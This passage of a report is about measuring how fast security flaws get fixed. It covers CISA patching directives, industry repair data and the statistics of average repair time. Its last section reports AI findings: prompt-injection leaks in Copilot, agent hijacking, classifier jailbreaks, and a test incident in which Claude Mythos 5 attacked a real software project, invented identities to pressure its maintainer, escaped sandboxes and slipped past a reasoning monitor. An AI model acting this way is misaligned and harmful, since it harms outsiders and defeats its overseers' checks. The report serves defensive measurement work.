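The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can issue compulsory orders, called binding operational directives (BODs), to civilian federal agencies. A 2015 directive gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws in systems connected to the internet, counted from the government's weekly scan report. In 2019, CISA's *BOD 19-02* replaced it with deadlines of 15 days for critical flaws and 30 for high-severity ones, counted from when the scanner first detected the flaw, even if the agency heard about it later.

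CISA's scanner also rechecked each flaw automatically, so an agency couldn't close a finding just by declaring it fixed. But it scanned only from the outside. If an agency put a faulty server behind a firewall, the flaw would disappear from the scan but remain on the server, mitigated but not remediated. The scans also covered only the internet addresses that agencies had registered, so a forgotten server produced no findings.

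An agency that missed a deadline had three working days to return a plan stating what was preventing the repair, any temporary protection and an expected completion date. An average repair time does not include this information.

BOD 19-02 ranked flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do. The base score doesn't reflect whether attackers are using the flaw. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021) counted 10,342 flaws rated critical or high, about 28 for every day of the year. Yet attackers had used less than 4% of all known flaws, according to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, and some of the worst attacks combined several flaws with lower ratings.

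BOD 22-01, issued in November 2021, therefore set deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers had already exploited, which it listed in a catalogue that began with 290 entries. Agencies usually had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its identifier dated from before 2021. CISA granted no waivers, and an agency that couldn't fix a machine in time had to take it off the network. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

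A flaw enters the catalogue only if there is a clear way to fix it. This makes sense for a list of jobs that agencies must do, but a flaw under attack with no known remedy has no deadline and so never counts as late. An organisation that applied the same rule to its AI findings would leave out the ones that are hardest to fix.

### Four questions in place of a score

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, replaced both directives and dropped the severity score. It sets each deadline by asking four questions:

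- Is the flaw in the catalogue of known exploited flaws?
- Can strangers reach the affected system over a public network?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

The answers can combine in 16 ways. *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the deadline for each combination. The following table condenses that list.

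| Risk factors present | Deadline |
|---|---|
| None, or total control only | Next scheduled major upgrade |
| Public exposure only, or automation only | 60 days |
| Automation and total control | 60 days |
| Known exploitation only | 14 days |
| Any other pair | 14 days |
| Any three | 3 days |
| All four | 3 days |

Agencies must also look for signs of a break-in when a flaw with a three-day deadline is known to be exploited and gives an attacker total control. The check matters because patching a flaw does not remove an intruder who has already used it. A two-day repair time would look excellent even if someone had been inside the system for a month.

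The three-day rule applies to flaws that meet at least three of the four criteria in the table. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, also described the threshold as "three or more" in AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* illustrated the rule with a flaw that meets all four, which could give the impression that all four are necessary.

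The same flaw can now have different deadlines on different machines. If attackers are exploiting a flaw that gives them total control, but the attack can't be automated, an agency has three days to fix it on a public web server and 14 days on an internal one. InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04* points out that moving the server off the public internet lengthens the deadline. The move reduces risk, but it can make records misleading. Suppose an agency misses the three-day deadline, takes the server offline on day 5 and patches it on day 10. A tracker that stores only the current deadline would show a repair four days early, so it also needs to keep the original deadline and the date of the change.

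An organisation could adapt the four questions for AI findings. For example, the customer-service assistant that followed a hidden instruction is open to the public, and an attacker could plant such instructions automatically but would gain only partial control. With no known attacks, the finding has two risk factors, and a fix would be due in 14 days. After the first real attack, it would have three risk factors and a fix would be due in 3 days, although the worst possible outcome, and so perhaps the severity rating, would be the same.

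The new rules are looser for some flaws. Suppose an agency takes 40 days to fix a high-severity flaw whose only risk factor is that it's on a public server. The repair would be ten days late under the 2019 directive but 20 days early under the 2026 one. As with Anthropic's changed testing interval, a fair comparison has to apply one rule to both periods.

The catalogue is also an imprecise guide to current danger. *Verizon DBIR* (Culafi, 2026) reports Verizon's finding that if attackers haven't used a flaw for a year, the chance of new attacks is about the same as if they had never used it. However, CISA said under BOD 22-01 that it would remove an entry only if the vendor's fix caused a bigger problem than the flaw. A flaw that attackers abandoned long ago can therefore keep a 14-day deadline.

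### The urgent 1%

Butera said that CISA had tried the new system on one large agency's flaws. About 1% fell into the three-day window, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. One agency may not be typical, but the split shows why a single average across all flaws would be of little use.

Suppose an agency has 10,000 flaws. It fixes 100 urgent ones in an average of 10 days, 3,900 others in 30 days, and the remaining 6,000, which are the least dangerous, in an upgrade after 200 days. The overall mean is 131.8 days. Cutting the urgent repairs to 2 days would be the most important improvement, but it would lower the mean only to 131.7 days. Bringing the upgrade forward by 30 days would lower the mean by 18 days.

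Whether agencies can meet the three-day deadline is uncertain. Butera said that CISA chose three days over 24 hours because it believed agencies could manage it. CyberScoop reported that Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue's section at CISA and now works for the security company runZero, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet the deadline. He also expected three-day deadlines to be frequent. There are no compliance figures yet, because the directive gave agencies 180 days to start meeting the timelines, according to VulnCheck. That period ends on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the government's security programme for cloud services, set the same date for cloud providers to adopt its matching rules.

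### Steady repairs and a growing backlog

Evidence from outside government suggests that organisations are falling behind. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully remediated 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to full resolution rose from 32 days to 43. The findings cover more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop.

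Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records, describes the same period differently. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, by its researcher Abbasi, reports that the median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days and that organisations closed more flaws than in any earlier year. Meanwhile, the number of recorded instances rose from 68.7 million in the 2022 data to 527.3 million in 2025.

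These results can all be true because they measure different things. An instance is one flaw on one machine, whereas full remediation means an organisation has fixed the flaw on every machine that had it. Suppose a flaw affects ten machines and the organisation patches them after 2, 3, 5, 8, 9, 9, 12, 16, 25 and 43 days. The median repair takes 9 days, but full remediation takes 43 because it is complete only when the last machine is patched.

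The more machines a flaw affects, the less likely an organisation is to fix them all, even if nobody works more slowly. Suppose each machine has a 95% chance of being fixed by the end of the year, independently of the others. The chance of fixing all of them is 0.95¹⁹ = 38% for a flaw on 19 machines and 0.95²⁶ = 26% for a flaw on 26. Under these assumptions, seven extra machines per flaw would be enough to produce the whole fall that Verizon found. The inputs are hypothetical, though, and real machines aren't independent, since one delayed upgrade can hold up fixes on hundreds of them.

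Verizon's data on cloud accounts shows a similar gap between fixing most instances and fixing all of them. Suppliers whose multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) was missing or badly configured resolved half of these findings within a month, but only 23% of the suppliers fixed all of theirs.

Growth in volume explains much of the rest. Abbasi reports that the share of instances still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw was 27% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Multiplying these shares by the number of instances gives the following approximate totals.

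| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 296 million | 527 million | +78% |
| Closed by day 28 | 216 million | 343 million | +59% |
| Still open at day 28 | 80 million | 184 million | +131% |

Organisations closed many more instances in 2025, but the workload grew faster, so the backlog more than doubled. Some of the 78% growth in workload may reflect Qualys scanning more machines and CISA's catalogue getting longer. Verizon found a smaller increase, about 50%, in the number of catalogue flaws the median organisation had to patch.

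The 9-day median also excludes open instances, so the 35% still open at day 28 can get older without changing the median.

Qualys measures closure time from detection, but it measures its 28-day figure from the date CISA lists the flaw. Organisations patched 63.7 million instances, 12% of the total, before the listing. These repairs have no duration when measured from the listing, so an average that left them out would exclude the fastest work and penalise the teams that did it.

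Verizon suggests that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching. runZero quotes Verizon's finding that organisations at their best fix only 30% to 40% of catalogue instances in the first week. Alex Pinto, the report's lead author, said in a presentation that patching faster is "impossible" at these volumes, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. The first week may well have such a limit, but the share still open at day 28 has varied a good deal, from about 45% in the 2022 data (31 million of 68.7 million) to 27% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Four years of data can't show whether the 2025 figure reflects a limit or just a bad year. Qualys, which sells automated repair, argues that only automated repair can close the gap.

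*Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, gives Verizon's 32 and 43 days as means, but they are medians. Qualys' *Threat Research Report* (2026) estimates that machines that manual patching can't reach stay exposed four to five times longer than the median, so the mean is probably much higher than the median.

### How a survival curve counts open findings

Verizon and Qualys avoid the problem of missing closure times by drawing a survival curve, which shows the share of findings still open over time. In the earlier example, the organisation closed four of its five critical findings after 2, 3, 4 and 31 days, and the fifth was still open after 60.

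| Time since the clock started | Findings open | Share open |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first fix | 5 | 100% |
| After day 2 | 4 | 80% |
| After day 3 | 3 | 60% |
| After day 4 | 2 | 40% |
| After day 31 | 1 | 20% |

The curve drops by 20 percentage points with each repair, then stays at 20% until the data ends on day 60. It shows that the typical repair is quick but one finding in five remains open. The median for all five findings is day 4, when the curve first falls to 50% or below.

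The area under the curve is the average time that the five findings have been open so far. Multiplying each share by the number of days it lasted gives (1 × 2) + (0.8 × 1) + (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 27) + (0.2 × 29) = 20 days, which matches the earlier minimum for their eventual mean. The five findings total 100 days of exposure, 60 of them from the open finding. The closed-only mean of 10 days is the other 40 days divided by the four closed findings.

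Qualys reports a similar pattern on a much larger scale for Follina, a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Eighty percent of the flaw's 33,000 days of exposure fell outside the early burst of patching that dashboards capture.

Real findings start on different dates, which makes the curve slightly harder to draw. Suppose a sixth critical finding is only 10 days old and still open. Nobody knows whether it will be open on day 31, so counting it as either open or closed on that day would be a guess. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses each finding only for as long as someone has observed it. At each repair, it multiplies the share still open by the proportion of the remaining findings that weren't fixed that day:

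- Day 2: one of six is fixed, so 5/6 = 83% remain open.
- Day 3: one of five is fixed, so 83% × 4/5 = 67%.
- Day 4: one of four is fixed, so 67% × 3/4 = 50%.
- Day 31: the sixth finding no longer counts, because its record stops at day 10. One of the other two is fixed, so 50% × 1/2 = 25%.

The method assumes that findings with short records will turn out like the older ones. That would be wrong if, for example, the organisation had recently started using a harder kind of test. The method also can't compensate for a small sample, and the 25% at the end depends on only two findings.

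### Better measures than a closed-only mean

When an average counts only closed findings, fixing the worst problem can make an organisation's result look worse. If the team repairs the fifth finding in the example after 300 days, the mean rises from 10 days to (40 + 300) ÷ 5 = 68 days. A manager whose bonus depends on the average therefore has an incentive to leave the finding open, or to wait for a quarter with many quick repairs to dilute it.

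The following table compares other measures just before and just after that repair, assuming a 14-day deadline.

| Measure | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of closed findings | 10 days | 68 days |
| Share of all findings fixed within 14 days | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% |
| Findings open past the deadline | 1 | 0 |
| Age of the oldest open finding | 300 days | None open |

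Fixing an overdue finding improves the last two measures but doesn't change the share fixed in time. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* recommends replacing mean time to remediate with the share fixed within the deadline for each of CISA's tiers. Tenable also supplied data to Verizon. In the 10,000-flaw example, this change would make the faster urgent repairs obvious, since the share fixed within three days could rise from almost none to nearly all.

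The calculation must include every finding whose deadline has passed, whether or not anyone has fixed it. Dividing by closed findings alone would give 3 ÷ 4, or 75%, before the old finding closes and 60% afterwards, so the team would again have an incentive to leave it open. Findings still within their deadline should stay out until it passes, even if the team has already fixed them. Otherwise a sudden batch of new findings would look like poor performance, or a batch of easy repairs would hide older failures.

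The percentage of findings fixed on time gives organisations no incentive to fix overdue ones, because a finding still open on day 15 lowers the score as much as one still open on day 300. It therefore needs to be reported with the number and ages of open findings. For overdue findings, the report also needs the details that BOD 19-02 required: what is blocking the repair, what protects the system in the meantime, and when the organisation expects to finish.

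## Google's simulation: whether a change in average repair time means anything

Even an average that accounts for open findings can move by chance, because one long repair can outweigh all the others. In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), Štěpán Davidovič, a reliability engineer at Google, studied this problem in service outages. Davidovič asked whether a company that had really shortened its outages would see its mean time to recovery improve, and whether a company that had changed nothing might see an improvement anyway.

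### The data and the simulation

Davidovič used outage records from three unnamed companies. Nash (2022) reports in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* that the records covered 798 incidents at Company A, 350 at Company B and 2,186 at Company C.

Most of the outages were short and a few were very long. At Company B the median was 67 minutes, but one outage in twenty lasted more than 528 minutes. Durations like these roughly follow a log-normal distribution, so their logarithms form a bell curve. The width of that curve, the log standard deviation, measures how uneven the durations are. *Measuring Incident Duration*, by John Benninghoff, estimates it at about 1.25 for Company B. On that estimate, the mean outage lasted about 153 minutes, more than twice the median.

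The simulation had four steps:

1. Split a company's incidents at random into two groups.
2. Shorten every incident in one group by 10%, as if the company had bought a product that always worked.
3. Compare the mean durations of the two groups.
4. Repeat many times with new random groups.

Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?*, from a company that sells incident-management software, quotes the results.

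| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in 2019 | 173 | 103 | 609 |
| Runs in which the mean got longer despite the improvement | 38% | 40% | 20% |
| Runs in which the mean fell by at least 15 minutes | 49% | 50% | 64% |

The last row is less serious than it looks, because a 10% cut at Company B is about 15 minutes, so roughly half the runs should show at least that much. The row above it is more serious, because a manager at Company B who bought a product that worked would have a 40% chance of seeing the average get worse.

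Davidovič also compared groups without shortening the incidents in either, and the mean still often looked much shorter or much longer. Benninghoff estimates that for Company B, with about 51 incidents in each group and no real change, the mean would appear to fall by 10% or more in about 39% of comparisons. With a real 10% improvement, it would do so in about 50%. A manager who sees a 10% fall therefore learns very little about whether anything improved.

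According to Benninghoff's summary, the median and the 95th percentile didn't work well either. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the durations and converts the result back, worked only with 500 or more incidents. Davidovič allowed exceptions for very large sets of similar events, such as the hard-disk failures that the storage company Backblaze counts, and for very large improvements, such as an 80% cut.

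### The repetition with public incident reports

Courtney Nash, a researcher at the software company Verica, collected public incident reports in the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID). The first VOID report, in 2021, found the same lopsided pattern, with 53% of incidents ending within two hours, according to InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations*.

For the 2022 report, Nash and colleagues repeated the simulation with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. Nash (2022) said in *Rethinking Reliability* that the average got longer in about a third of the runs, even though the incidents in one group had become shorter. In *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, Nash added that only one company, which had thousands of incidents, came close to a reliable result, and that even its average was sometimes wrong.

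The trade publication CSO reported that the VOID had concluded that a 10% cut in repair times produced no reliable fall in the average at any sample size. That is too strong as a general rule, because random error shrinks as the sample grows. But very few organisations have enough incidents for this to help.

The repetition also turned up a problem that larger samples can't solve. Nash found no correlation between an incident's duration and its severity, apart from a tiny effect at two companies. One company's quarterly average looked terrible because updating some logs had taken 116 hours. Restricting MTTR to critical findings removes cases like that one, but a 30-day repair still isn't necessarily more dangerous than a 3-day one.

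### Six critical findings a quarter

Critical AI findings are usually much rarer than outages. Suppose an organisation fixes six a quarter, and the repair times follow a log-normal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1, so they vary somewhat less than Company B's outage times. The standard deviation of the repair times is √(e − 1) = 1.31 times their mean. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the quarter's average and the true long-run average, is 1.31 ÷ √6, or about 53% of the mean. With Company B's log standard deviation of 1.25, it would be 79%.

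Suppose a chart for the board shows MTTR falling from 20 days to 15, a 25% improvement. With six findings in each quarter, total repair time fell from 120 days to 90. If one repair took 5 days and a similar one took 35 the quarter before, that alone would account for the whole difference.

The table below gives roughly how often the chart would show a fall or a rise from one quarter to the next, depending on what really happened.

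| Real change in repair times | Chart shows a fall of 25% or more | Chart shows a rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 50% |
| 25% shorter | 50% | 33% |
| 50% shorter | 73% | 15% |

Even if nothing had changed, the board would see average repair time fall by at least 25% in one quarter out of three. If repairs had become 25% faster, the average would rise just as often. Even if every repair time were halved, there would be a 15% chance of a rise. Combining four quarters gives 24 findings and a standard error of 27%, which is still larger than the improvement on the chart.

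Switching to the median would help only a little. With six findings, it is nearly as erratic as the mean.

### Whether to abandon the average

Nash thinks organisations should stop using MTTR and study individual incidents instead. For executives who want numbers, Nash suggests counting the people and teams involved in each incident, the staff who read the reports afterwards, and near misses.

Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer, has a more radical objection because he believes that incident durations follow a power law, in which extremely long incidents are more common than in a log-normal distribution. In Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024), he simulated months with 25 incidents each, drawn from a power law with a true mean of 15 minutes. The monthly average began below 5 minutes, jumped to about 12 in the third month, fell steadily until the eighth and rose sharply in the twelfth. The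 underlying distribution was the same throughout, though a manager would probably have an explanation for each of these changes.

Hochstein used invented data and acknowledges that the simulation doesn't prove that real incidents behave this way. He suggests that organisations check whether a few long incidents cause most of their total downtime. This check can't distinguish a power law from a log-normal distribution, because in a log-normal distribution as uneven as Company B's, the longest fifth of incidents would also account for about two-thirds of the downtime. The distinction matters because the average becomes more accurate reasonably quickly with larger samples under a log-normal distribution, but extremely slowly under some power laws.

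In *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), Hochstein adds that a sample mean can't describe a process that isn't under statistical control, meaning one whose variation is too irregular to predict. Incidents are irregular almost by definition, since they happen when a system has gone out of control. This argument is weaker for critical findings from scheduled tests, which go through a planned repair process, but it still partly applies if one finding needs a new filter and the next needs the developer to retrain the model.

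Benninghoff agrees that organisations should drop the ordinary mean but thinks they should keep measuring durations. He ran his own simulation to find out how much data an organisation needs to detect an improvement. He drew two groups of durations from the distribution he had fitted to Company B, shortened the durations in one group, and counted how often a standard statistical test on their logarithms detected the improvement.

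| Real improvement | Incidents in each group | How often the test detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 76% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 98% |

An organisation with 100 incidents a year would therefore need 40 years of records before a 10% improvement and 40 years after it to detect the change. It could detect a halving with one year on each side, so Benninghoff is more optimistic than Davidovič about detecting large changes. For small changes, Benninghoff requires 4,000 incidents in each group and Davidovič 500, probably because their standards of proof differ. With 500 incidents in each group, the geometric mean would move in the right direction about 91% of the time, but the change would often be too small to pass Benninghoff's test.

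Benninghoff would therefore use durations only when the sample or the change is very large, and would use the geometric mean instead of the ordinary one. He also assumes that the incidents are broadly similar. The 2022 VOID report found that some companies' durations weren't log-normal, and Benninghoff suspects that they had mixed different kinds of incident. He thinks durations are most useful for comparing many organisations, since 80 organisations could collect as much data in one year as a single organisation could in 80.

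Few AI developers could meet these conditions alone. With a log standard deviation of 1 and six critical findings a quarter, a developer would need about 13 years of findings before a change and 13 after it to show a 25% improvement in repair time by Benninghoff's standard. To show that repair times had halved, it would need a little over two years on each side. A board can reasonably ask for evidence that repair times have halved, but not for evidence of a 25% improvement.

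The argument hasn't persuaded everyone to give up the metric. In Google's *This is Fine! with Colette Alexander and Clint Byrum* (2026), a podcast recorded at a conference for reliability engineers, Byrum said Davidovič had "killed" MTTR, and both guests complained that a keynote speaker had brought it back. In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, de Vesine and Luck (2025) agree that such averages mislead when incidents are rare, but argue that engineers can't just tell managers not to measure. They also have to offer something better.

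### Mean against median

The long repairs that make the mean unstable also cause much of the harm. In *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, Brooker (2026) explains that a customer is more likely to run into a long outage than a short one because it lasts longer. In his example, the median outage lasts 30 minutes and one in a hundred lasts 10 hours or more. The company's mean is just over an hour, but Brooker calculates that the mean customers experience is about six hours.

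The average outage that a customer runs into lasts six hours. Brooker's formula measures how much longer the customer must wait from that moment, which is about three hours. Either way, the company's mean understates the problem, and its median understates it further. Brooker also opposes trimmed averages, which discard the longest cases.

The same weighting applies to findings. In the earlier example, the four closed findings took 2, 3, 4 and 31 days, a mean of 10. If people used the system equally every day, the average user who encountered one of these weaknesses would have encountered one that stayed open for about 25 days. That figure is closer to what users faced than the mean or the median.

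The mean and median time to remediate can both fall while the backlog of unfixed flaws grows. HackerOne, which runs programmes in which outside researchers report security flaws, published an example. In *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow*, Aggarwal and Singh analysed reports on the company's platform for the twelve months to March 2026. The mean time to remediate fell by about 80% and the median by more than 70%, but the number of flaws fixed each month fell by about 46%, and the backlog of confirmed, unfixed flaws grew more than 21-fold.

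Changes this large across a whole platform are unlikely to be due to chance. The mean fell further than the median, which can happen only if the slow repairs took less time or dropped out of the calculation. Teams may have become much faster at difficult repairs, or they may have stopped finishing them, in which case those flaws are in the backlog and no longer count toward the average.

A small example shows that the second explanation could produce all three falls by itself. Suppose a team closes 13 findings in a month, after 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10, 12, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 80 days. The mean is 20 days and the median is 10. A year later the team works at the same speed but closes only the seven easiest. The mean falls 80% to 4 days, and the median falls 70% to 3 days. The number of fixes falls 46%, and six findings a month go into the backlog.

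HackerOne's data can't show how much of the improvement came this way. Aggarwal and Singh believe teams did get faster at individual repairs, but suggest teams might also be choosing which flaws to fix. Critical flaws followed the same pattern. Their mean time to remediate improved by about 73%, while the share resolved fell from over 83% to under 40% and the backlog grew about 25-fold.

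## Flaws in AI models: when a finding counts as fixed

Aggarwal and Singh could count repairs because a software flaw is usually either there or gone, and an engineer can check a patch by running the attack again. Bad behaviour in an AI model usually occurs in some fraction of attempts. A model might break a rule in 39% of attempts before a fix and 3% afterwards, and someone has to decide whether that closes the finding. Developers can put a filter around the model, give it a new instruction, train it further or replace it with a successor, but the old behaviour may survive any of these fixes.

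### A data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025 the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would follow them and leak internal data without anyone clicking anything. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10.

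Microsoft had a fix ready by April, but TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that the company delayed the release after its engineers found more vulnerabilities in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May, and Aim published its research on 11 June. The repair took about three months if it counts as finished when the first fix was ready, and four to five if it counts as finished when customers were safe. The longer figure is the right one because customers remain exposed until the fix is installed.

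The delay made Microsoft's remediation time look worse, though delaying was probably the better decision. If the company had shipped the April fix after 90 days, closed the finding, and logged the problems from May as a new finding that took 30 days, its average would have been 60 days instead of almost 150. Customers would have been exposed for just as long.

Microsoft said it had fully mitigated the flaw and no customers were affected. The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months* cites experts who see a deeper problem in the way AI agents mix trusted and untrusted data. Willison (2025), a software developer, called the flaw an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen other products. Microsoft could close this route, but an assistant may still obey instructions in the material it reads, and that general weakness needs its own entry in the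 list of findings.

### What government testers found in 2025

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI, the US testing centre, had early access to it and then tested the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

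This was the fastest of the repairs and the most like an ordinary patch. CAISI had combined two conventional software flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent. Fixing any one of the three stops the combined attack, so a developer can close such a finding without making the model any better at resisting hijacking. OpenAI doesn't say which of the three it fixed. The repair time was also measured from a late start, because CAISI at first thought the two flaws were useless to attackers and only later found a way to exploit them.

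From May 2025, Britain's AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. These led to product changes, corrections to policy enforcement, and further training of OpenAI's classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. OpenAI can retest a product change much as it would a patch, but further training only produces a classifier that misses fewer attacks. OpenAI reports AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger, but at the end AISI could still get past them using sophisticated techniques that triggered many alerts.

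The two institutes also tested Anthropic's classifiers before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives five examples of their findings. Three involved universal jailbreaks, which work for a wide range of harmful requests.

| Finding | What Anthropic did | Could it close the finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions that bypassed the classifiers | Patched the weaknesses | Yes, after a retest |
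| A universal jailbreak that evaded detection | Rebuilt the safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness | Yes, after a retest with new attacks of the same class |
| Harmful requests in disguise | Improved detection | Only if the remaining rate met a target |
| Universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defences | Improved the filters in specific places | Only if the remaining rate met a target |
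| An automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards | No |

Anthropic gives no dates for the reports or the fixes, so outsiders can't calculate any of the remediation times. Rebuilding the safeguards was the most extensive repair in the list but probably took much longer than the patch, so it would make the company look worse in an average.

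### Claude Mythos 5 in the British test

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In ten runs, the AI agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 (21%), and the tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 21% is only a rough guide, because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

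AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but containment took three days counted from the first action in the incident, on 25 July. The institute then began to restrict internet access, monitor tests live and check that each task can be solved by the intended route. These steps address AISI's own weakness, giving capable agents open internet access without watching them as they worked, but they don't change the model. The incident should therefore be recorded as two findings, one for AISI to fix and one for Anthropic.

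Anthropic's finding is much harder to close. At launch, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. In September, it analysed four related incidents from other hacking tests, including one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. It then built new tests from elements of the incidents. In one of these tests, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause, so it had nothing specific to remove. It suspects that changes in training explain why its newer models do better.

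A review of AISI's own incident followed on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, against 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI tried a simple fix, repeatedly editing the model's summary of its work to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate didn't fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

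Filters did better. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Evaluators had run the models without these classifiers, as is normal in such tests. Public users therefore had a mitigation before anyone discovered the problem, but testers working without the filters will face it for as long as Mythos 5 is in use. Anthropic also tried a new safeguard on the old incidents, a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated.

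### Stopping the clock on a rate

Anthropic also tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a program from everything else. The test has more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model can solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

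The times in the following table run from 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5. If Anthropic measured the 39% later, times counted from the measurement would be shorter.

| The clock stops when | Date | Remediation time | Rate at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has added monitoring and hardened its test environments | By 31 August | At most 83 days | Still 39% in the model itself |
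| Mythos 5.1 comes out | 1 September | 84 days | 21% in the successor |
| Mythos 5.2 comes out | 9 November | 153 days | 3.1% in the successor |
| Anthropic withdraws Mythos 5 (hypothetically, 60 days after 5.2 comes out) | 8 January 2027 | 213 days | 3.1% in the successor |
| The rate reaches zero | Not yet | None; the finding was 179 days old on 5 December | 3.1% in the successor |

The date in the first row comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes changes the company made after the July incidents. Those changes count as a fix here only if they would also stop the behaviour in the sandbox test.

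A successor fixes the problem only for people who switch to it. Suppose 20% of this kind of work stays on Mythos 5 after Mythos 5.2 comes out. The combined failure rate is 0.2 × 39% + 0.8 × 3.1% = 10.3%, and the old model causes three-quarters of the remaining failures. The finding should stay open for each model until that model meets the target or nobody can use it any more. The date of the first effective mitigation should be listed with the finding as a separate figure.

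A failure rate of zero is too strict a target because no test can confirm it. If a future model got through all 1,800 scenarios without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.17% (3 ÷ 1,800, the usual approximation for 95% confidence), or almost 1,700 failures in a million such tasks.

An organisation has to choose some other target, and the choice largely determines the result. Mythos 5.1 would meet a target of 25% on day 84. Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September and scored 3.3%, would meet a target of 5% on day 105 for customers who could use it instead, and Mythos 5.2 would meet it on day 153. Nobody could tell whether Mythos 5.2 had met a target of 3%, because its result of 3.1% in 1,800 scenarios is consistent with a true rate from 2.3% to 3.9%. The organisation should therefore fix the target and the number of tests before it starts work on the repair.

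These rates don't measure behavior in ordinary use, where tasks rarely require a model to escape from anything. The drop may also be smaller than it looks, because Mythos 5.2 wrote that it might be in a test more often than other recent Claude models did.

Adding an instruction to one product can fix a fault there but leave it in the model. Suppose a model fails to mention obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file. The developer adds an instruction to report them to its own programming tool, but customers who use the model outside that tool don't get the instruction. If the model leaves out an obstacle in 10% of tasks without the instruction and 2% with it, and the tool handles 60% of tasks, the overall rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%. A dashboard that recorded only the tool's result would show 2%.

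### Retests and regressions

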